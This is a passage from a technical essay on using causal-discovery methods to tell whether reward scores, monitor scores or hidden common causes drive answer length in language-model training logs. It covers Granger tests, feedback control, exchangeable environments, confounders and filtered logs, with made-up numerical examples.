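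The policy is also a hidden common cause of everything in the log. Suppose an update makes the model start checking its work. The monitor's scores rise immediately, but answers get longer only several updates later. Past values of M then help to predict length, so the test returns M → B even though no update used M. *A new Granger causality measure for eliminating the confounding influence* (2019) found in simulations that a hidden input created a false arrow when it reached the two series at different times, but not when it reached them at the same time. *Testing Granger Non-Causality in Panels with Cross-Sectional Dependencies* (2022) suggests rejecting any pair in which each series predicts the other. This rule removes some false arrows, but it would not remove this one if length did not also predict M. Repeating the test on several runs would not help if the monitor's scores changed first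 in all of them.

M can still be useful as a check, because it cannot affect later lengths and so every M → B result is a false positive. A developer with several monitors could count these false positives before deciding how much to trust an S → B result.

Average score may also be the wrong variable to test. GRPO compares each score with its group's average, so adding five points to every score would leave the updates unchanged. Average length is more likely to depend on whether longer answers score higher than shorter ones within a group. Although this is not an established method, a developer could log the within-group covariance between length and score at each update, for S and for M, and test whether it predicts the next change in length.

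She should also use every update instead of only the saved checkpoints. *Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes* (2016) notes that keeping only some of the time points does not strictly preserve ordinary Granger causality. If 200 updates separate two checkpoints, S can affect length many times between them, and S and length may seem to change at the same time.

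### A penalty that removes the variation

Suppose S includes a heavy penalty for every token above or below 500, and the trained model always writes exactly 500 tokens. The penalty drives the behaviour, because training without it would produce different lengths. But every recorded length is the same, so length can't covary with S, M or anything else, and direction tests have no variation to analyse. In practice lengths might vary between 495 and 505, but those differences would mostly reflect the model's errors in hitting the target.

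Kennaway shows that this is normal for control systems, such as thermostats. In one simulation, a controller adjusted its output to hold a variable at zero despite an outside disturbance. The output directly affected the variable, but their correlation was only 0.002. The correlation between the output and the disturbance was −0.999, although the disturbance affected the output only through the controlled variable.

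In the length example, the disturbance is that some questions tend to get long answers. If the reference model writes 900 tokens for one question and 300 for another, and the trained model writes 500 for both, training has removed 400 tokens from the first answer and added 200 to the second. A developer who compares the two models can see that something holds length at 500, but not which score was responsible.

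Many methods of causal discovery assume faithfulness, meaning that causal links produce visible statistical dependence unless the causal structure itself implies otherwise. The usual defence of this assumption is that effects rarely cancel exactly. This defence works for the earlier loop, where changing one slope from −0.5 to −0.4 would restore the correlation. But a controller removes the correlation by working as intended, and Kennaway argues that small changes to its settings do not restore it. *Constraint-Based Causal Discovery using Partial Ancestral Graphs in the presence of Cycles* (Mooij and Claassen, 2020) proves that a standard algorithm based on conditional independence can give correct results for systems with feedback, but the proof requires a version of faithfulness.

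A related problem arises when a system responds to a change and then returns to its earlier state, which biologists call perfect adaptation. *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems* (Blom and Mooij, 2023) describes a bathtub with a running tap and an open drain. Enlarging the drain makes water leave faster at first. The water level then falls, which lowers the pressure until the outflow matches the inflow again. Once the tub has settled, the size of the drain affects the water level but not the outflow.

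Training could behave the same way if the software raised the length penalty whenever answers averaged more than 500 tokens and lowered it whenever they averaged less. Harder prompts might lengthen answers until the penalty rose enough to bring the average back to 500. Across settled runs, prompt difficulty would be related to the penalty but not to average length.

Adaptation can also reverse the causal direction inferred from data. Blom and Mooij simulated a chain of proteins in which RAF activates MEK, MEK activates ERK, and ERK inhibits an earlier step. Interpreted in the usual way, the output of a simple causal discovery algorithm implied that MEK causes RAF. They did not find the full pattern in real protein data at a 1% significance level, so the reversal is firmly established only for their model.

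They say the most direct way to detect adaptation is to change an input and record what happens over time. For the length penalty, the useful evidence comes early in the run, while answers are still moving towards 500 tokens, so a developer who keeps only the final checkpoint loses it.

### Runs with different reward settings

If each row is a complete run, the developer can include a column for the reward setting, such as the weight of a length penalty. She chose the setting before training began, so the lengths in that run cannot have influenced it. She therefore knows the direction of causation and only has to estimate how much the setting changes length.

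This only works if she doesn't choose settings in response to earlier results. If she raises the penalty whenever a pilot run produces long answers, and keeps the same prompts, high penalties will tend to be paired with prompts that produce long answers. The penalty may then seem weaker than it is, or even seem to lengthen answers. Assigning settings to runs at random avoids this.

The penalty setting is the cause to analyse, not the average score at the end of the run. A heavier penalty changes both the answers and the scale on which the grader scores them, so final length and final score are both effects of the setting. M may also vary between runs because the answers vary, but it does not affect the weights. If the developer replaced the monitor and repeated a run with the same random seed on fully reproducible software, she would get the same weights. She can learn this by reading the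 training code.

The number of runs limits how precisely she can measure the effect. Suppose average length varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 60 tokens. With four runs at each of two settings, as in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 42 tokens. The difference would have to exceed roughly 100 tokens to be significant at the 5% level. Logging 100,000 more episodes from each run would barely reduce the standard error, because the uncertainty comes from differences between runs. The random-reward runs showed that training can change behaviour even when the scores are uninformative, so one of the settings should use uninformative scores.

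### Combining logs from several environments

Logs from several sources can sometimes show a causal direction that one log can't. The basis for this is the causal de Finetti theorem, which Guo, Tóth and colleagues (2022) proved in *Causal de Finetti*. It applies to exchangeable rows, whose order carries no information. Bruno de Finetti had shown that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone drew a hidden parameter at random, then used it to draw each row independently.

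Guo and colleagues extend this to pairs. For B → S, their theorem has two conditions:

1. The pairs of length and score are exchangeable.
2. Once the lengths of some answers are known, the length of a further answer provides no information about their scores.

If both hold, the sequence behaves as if it had two hidden parameters that are statistically independent. One, θ, sets the distribution of lengths, and the other, ψ, sets how the grader turns length into a score:

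P(b₁, s₁, …, b_N, s_N) = ∫∫ ∏ p(sₙ | bₙ, ψ) · p(bₙ | θ) dμ(θ) dν(ψ)

Here θ is drawn from the distribution μ, and ψ from the distribution ν. This gives the independence of cause and mechanism a precise statistical meaning.

To use the theorem, an analyst needs many environments, each with its own θ and ψ, and at least two rows from each. A single log is not enough, because it contains only one draw of each parameter. If neither parameter varies, the rows are independent and the second condition holds in both directions. Reizinger, Guo and colleagues (2024) later proved in *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* that only one of the two needs to vary.

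In a made-up example, a frozen model answers many sets of prompts. In half of the sets 20% of its answers are long, and in the other half 80% are. In every set, the same grader approves 90% of long answers and 30% of short ones. The analyst draws two answers from each set. If the first is long, its chance of approval is 90% whatever the length of the second, as B → S requires. But if the first is approved, its chance of being long is 81% when the second is also approved and 63% when it isn't, which rules out S → B.

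Reward training links the policy to the grader, so θ and ψ are no longer independent across a set of training runs, and the runs are not an ideal collection of environments. Suppose half of the runs use the grader above and end with 80% long answers. The other half use a grader with the opposite preference, which approves 30% of long answers and 90% of short ones, and they end with 20% long answers. The table compares the two cases.

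| Environments | Chance that a long answer is approved, if the other is long / short | Chance that an approved answer is long, if the other is approved / rejected | Direction inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts, one grader | 90% / 90% | 81% / 63% | B → S |
| Different runs, each trained on its own grader | 86% / 60% | 50% / 50% | S → B |

The test gives the wrong direction for the training runs. Each model has adapted to its own grader, so every run has an approval rate of 78%. The scores therefore look like a stable cause, and the rule connecting them to length seems to vary from run to run.

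A monitor that applied the first grader's rule in every run would still give B → M. The error would therefore distinguish S from M here, but it is not a reliable sign of training, because a monitor whose preferences changed along with the grader's would produce the same error. A developer who varied the grader also already knows which score she trained on.

She could make θ and ψ independent again by randomly assigning graders to the finished models, but the result would only show whether those graders respond to length. Checkpoints of a single run do not qualify as environments, because their order matters and each one depends on the one before it.

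Another obstacle is the number of environments needed. Guo and colleagues simulated between 100 and 4,000 environments, with two rows from each, and the share of causal directions inferred correctly approached 100% as environments were added. Few developers could afford even 100 full training runs. The theorem also assumes that there are no hidden variables. Its proof covers only variables with a limited set of categories, although they expect it to extend to continuous ones. They leave open what happens when environments are correlated, as runs from the same base model probably would be.

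## Hidden common causes and filtered logs

In an ordinary episode, a developer already knows that the score did not cause the length. She doesn't know whether length affects the score or whether something else, such as a hard prompt, affects both. Mooij and colleagues note that epidemiologists and economists often know which way any effect would run, but not whether a hidden common cause explains the data. They explicitly do not claim that their methods can distinguish an effect from a hidden common cause. The methods assume that there are no common causes and no filtering.

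### Common causes in a reward log

Prompt difficulty is the most obvious candidate for a hidden common cause. Hard prompts can lead to long answers and low scores even if the grader ignores length. Topic can have a similar effect. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that work-related prompts tend to get formal answers, which makes it hard to separate the effect of tone from the effect of topic. Users are a common cause too if they both write the prompts and rate the answers. In one of the paper's examples, medical experts ask about niche subjects, get answers full of jargon, and like detailed answers more than other users do.

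The policy and the judge may also come from the same base model. In a log with one policy and one judge, the base model is the same in every row, so it can't produce a correlation by itself. But on topics where the base model has more knowledge, the policy may write more and the judge may give higher scores. If a log pools several policies and judges, the base model varies between rows and can itself be a common cause.

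### How precision can look like causation

The following example is made up. Suppose harder prompts get longer answers and also higher scores, because the grader gives credit for attempting them. Length has no effect on the score. If Z is the difficulty of the prompt, then

B = Z + noise and S = Z + noise

where the two noises are independent of each other and of Z. All three have uniform distributions centred on zero, and Z and the noise in S both have a standard deviation of 1.

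An analyst fits a straight line in each direction and checks whether the spread of the residuals changes with the supposed cause. One simple measure is the correlation between the squared supposed cause and the squared residual, which is zero if the supposed cause and the residual are independent.

| Standard deviation of the noise in B | Correlation of squares, B as cause | Correlation of squares, S as cause | Forced decision |
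|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.43 | B → S |
| 0.1 | −0.0003 | −0.42 | B → S |
| 0.5 | −0.06 | −0.27 | B → S |
| 1 | −0.14 | −0.14 | Tie |
| 2 | −0.13 | −0.06 | S → B |

Neither variable causes the other in any row. When B has no noise, it equals Z, so the score is exactly B plus independent noise. Even a test that can return no answer would then identify B as the cause. As the noise in B grows, the result becomes a tie and then reverses, because the test is detecting which column follows difficulty more closely.

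The same thing can happen with two graders. Suppose S comes from one judge and M is the average of three equally noisy judges, all responding to the quality of the answer. Averaging cuts the error variance to a third, so the test would indicate that M causes S.

A developer could check for a hidden common cause by having the judge grade every answer several times, averaging the scores, and inferring the causal direction again. If length affects the score and the additive model is right, averaging doesn't change the inferred direction. If the direction changes from B → S to S → B, a common cause is a likely explanation. But averaging removes only the judge's randomness, so an unchanged direction doesn't rule out a common cause.

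In *Identifying confounders using additive noise models*, Janzing, Peters and colleagues (2012) tried to detect a hidden common cause directly. They assumed that each column is a function of a hidden variable plus independent noise. Their algorithm fits a curve through the scatterplot and uses each point's position along the curve as an estimate of the hidden variable. It chooses the positions so that they and the two sets of residuals are as independent of one another as possible. With 150 air-pressure readings from two weather stations, the positions almost completely recovered the order in which the stations took the readings, as expected if time was the common cause.

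However, they proved only a partial result about when this works, and they deliberately treat very unequal noise as a sign of causation. In one of their simulations, a hidden variable produced both columns, but one column had much less noise. They concluded that this column caused the other, and a direct additive-noise model also fitted well (p = 0.97). They argue that a quantity and a slightly noisy measurement of it are practically the same thing, and that no mathematical rule determines how much noise is too much. Treating the two as the same is reasonable for prediction but not for intervention, because changing the measurement doesn't change the quantity. For example, padding an answer doesn't make its prompt harder, just as warming a thermometer with your hand doesn't heat the room.

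### Filtered logs

Filtering a log can link unrelated signals, as it did for the mechanic's cars. In another made-up example, software flags 20% of answers as too long and, independently, 5% as low-scoring. To save storage, the developer keeps only episodes with at least one flag. Out of 10,000 episodes, the log looks like this:

| | Low-score flag | No low-score flag |
|---|---|---|
| Length flag | 100 | 1,900 |
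| No length flag | 400 | 7,600 (deleted) |

In the rows she keeps, 5% of the answers with a length flag also have a low-score flag, compared with 100% of the answers without a length flag. The correlation between the flags is −0.87, so writing more appears to protect an answer from a low score.

A method that has to choose a cause using HSIC, with kernels of width 1, would select the length flag. If the developer raised the length limit so that only 2% of answers got that flag, the same method would select the low-score flag instead.

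An experiment can go wrong in the same way if she filters the results. Mooij and colleagues warn that intervening and then selecting generally gives a different result from selecting and then intervening. Suppose she pads every answer past the original limit and then applies the filter. Every episode now has a length flag, so the filter keeps them all, and the share with a low-score flag falls from 21% to 5%. Padding has changed no scores, and the share falls only because the filter no longer deletes any episodes. She should compare scores before any filtering, and a log meant for causal analysis should include the episodes that raised no flag, or at least a random sample of them.

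### Simulations with a confounder

Additive-noise methods can still find the right direction when one variable affects the other and a hidden common cause influences both. Mooij and colleagues simulated 100 pairs of variables, with 1,000 points each, in which a hidden variable typically influenced both variables about as strongly as the cause influenced the effect. Across these pairs, their other simulations and the real benchmark, the HSIC-based methods were right between 63% and 85% of the time. The simulated noise wasn't additive and both variables had measurement error, so the methods worked despite several violations of their assumptions.

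But every one of those pairs contained a real effect, so the simulations don't show how often the methods would report an effect when there was only a common cause. That is the error a developer should worry about here, and a method that must choose a direction would make it every time.

Abstaining helps only if the common cause makes both models fail. *Statistical Inference for Bivariate Functional Causal Discovery* assumes there are no common causes, and its main simulations vary the shape of the relationship and the noise without adding one. In the earlier example, when the noise in B is 0.1, the false model from B to S is so close to correct that a test might need a very large log to reject it.

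### Models that allow hidden variables

Some methods include the hidden variable in the model. They have to account for its effect on the fitted slope, which Ni gives for a linear model. If length raises the score by b per unit, and a hidden variable H affects length with strength λ_B and score with strength λ_S, the slope of score on length is

b + λ_B · λ_S · Var(H) / Var(B)

In the example, b is 0 but the slope is close to 1 when B has little noise. If everything is Gaussian, a different b and a different confounder can produce the same joint distribution, so no amount of data can distinguish the two cases.

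Non-Gaussian variables contain more information. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of Causal Direction under an Arbitrary Number of Latent Confounders*, use cumulants, which summarise the shape of a distribution. The second cumulant is the variance, and the third measures skewness. For columns centred on zero, the third-order joint cumulants are averages of products such as B·B·S. Suppose first that S = γB + N, with no hidden variable. If c is the average of B³, the average of B²S is γc and the average of BS² is γ²c. Therefore

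average(B³) · average(BS²) − average(B²S)² = 0

If B and N are both skewed and γ isn't zero, the corresponding expression with B and S swapped is not zero, and this difference shows the direction.

Each hidden variable adds another source of variation, so the method needs larger tables of higher-order cumulants. With m hidden variables, it uses cumulants of order 2m + 3, so the fifth order for one hidden variable and the ninth for three. The determinant of each table replaces the expression above. The determinant is zero in only one direction if B causes S, and in both directions if the columns share only hidden causes. In theory, a developer could use this to distinguish an effect of length from a common cause.

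High-order cumulants are very hard to estimate, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. With 10,000 rows of a Gaussian column with variance 1, the standard error is about 0.02 for the third cumulant, 0.11 for the fifth and 6 for the ninth. In a skewed version of the earlier example, B's own noise distinguishes a common cause from an effect of B. If that noise is exponential with a standard deviation of 0.1, its fifth cumulant is 0.00024, hundreds of times smaller than the standard error.

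The method also uses only odd-order cumulants, which are all zero for symmetric distributions such as the uniform. The developer must also get the number of hidden variables right. Chen and colleagues state that tables larger than necessary still give the correct direction. But their formula for the rank implies that both determinants are then zero, which would make a real effect look like a common cause.

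Their model assumes that the hidden variables are non-Gaussian. *Bayesian Causal Discovery with Cycles and Latent Confounders* (2025) assumes that hidden confounders are Gaussian but each variable's own noise is not. The reason for assuming Gaussian confounders is that many small unmeasured influences tend to add up to a bell curve, which is less convincing if one factor, such as difficulty, dominates. *Using Heteroscedasticity for Causal Discovery under Hidden Confounding* (2026) relies instead on noise whose variance is not constant. An analyst needs to know something about the unrecorded variables to choose between these methods.

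Schkoda and Drton (2023), in *Goodness-of-fit tests for linear non-Gaussian structural equation models*, test only whether any linear model fits the data, with or without one hidden common cause. For two variables, they test relations among second- and third-order cumulants if the model has no hidden variable, and among cumulants up to the sixth order if it has one. They sorted 99 real cause-effect pairs by whether a linear model was tenable without a confounder, tenable with one, or untenable either way.

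These tests don't show the direction of causation. A developer could use them before running LiNGAM to check whether a linear model without confounding is clearly wrong, but passing the tests wouldn't prove that there are no confounders. In simulations, the tests became less likely to detect an extra confounder when it was very strong. Schkoda and Drton suggest that such a confounder outweighs the other sources of variation, so the data look as if they came from a single source.

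### Recording the common cause

A developer can record more possible common causes than most scientists can, including the prompt, its topic, the user, the checkpoint, the judge's version and the limit on answer length. She can also estimate the prompt's difficulty from how often the reference model solves it.

The simplest way to use these records is to compare several answers to the same prompt, as Mahmoud and colleagues did across checkpoints. This holds difficulty and topic fixed without the need to measure them. In the earlier example, subtracting each prompt's average length and average score leaves only the two independent noise terms, so the correlation disappears. The developer could then answer their question with an ordinary correlation instead of a direction test.

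If a correlation remains after subtracting each prompt's averages, a direction test may still be worth running, but the subtraction changes the data. With two answers per prompt, each adjusted length or score is half the difference between the two answers' values. This removes all skewness and halves the excess kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are compared with a Gaussian's), leaving less of the non-Gaussianity that LiNGAM uses to infer direction. Groups of 16 keep about 90% of the skewness. If the grader's response to length is curved, the adjusted score is no longer a function of the adjusted length plus independent noise, so the additive model can fail even in the true direction, from length to score.

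Alternatively, the analyst can include the recorded cause in the regression. Ni describes a version of the additive-noise method for several variables, which looks for a variable whose residual is independent of all the others. For a reward log, the analyst would predict the score from length and difficulty together, then check the residual against both. This takes more data than fitting a curve to one input, and it works only if she has measured difficulty well. Suppose her estimate correlates with true difficulty at 0.89, and the noise in B is 0.1. Adjusting for the estimate lowers the correlation between length and score only from 0.70 to 0.40, although the true effect is zero.

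Adjustment also requires overlap, which means the log must contain both short and long answers to hard prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show how much overlap matters in an experiment where raters judged answers for either helpfulness or harmlessness. They trained three reward models that were told each rater's objective. When the objective always matched the type of prompt in the training data, all three models were right less than 55% of the time on mismatched cases. Their accuracy improved as the training data included more mismatches.

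Some common causes, such as the worked examples discussed earlier, vary between answers to the same prompt, and the developer would need another grader to record them. She should be careful about adjusting for anything that happens after the answer, including M. If M increases with both length and accuracy, then among answers with the same M, the longer ones will tend to be less accurate. Adjusting for M would therefore create a link between length and accuracy, just as filtering does.
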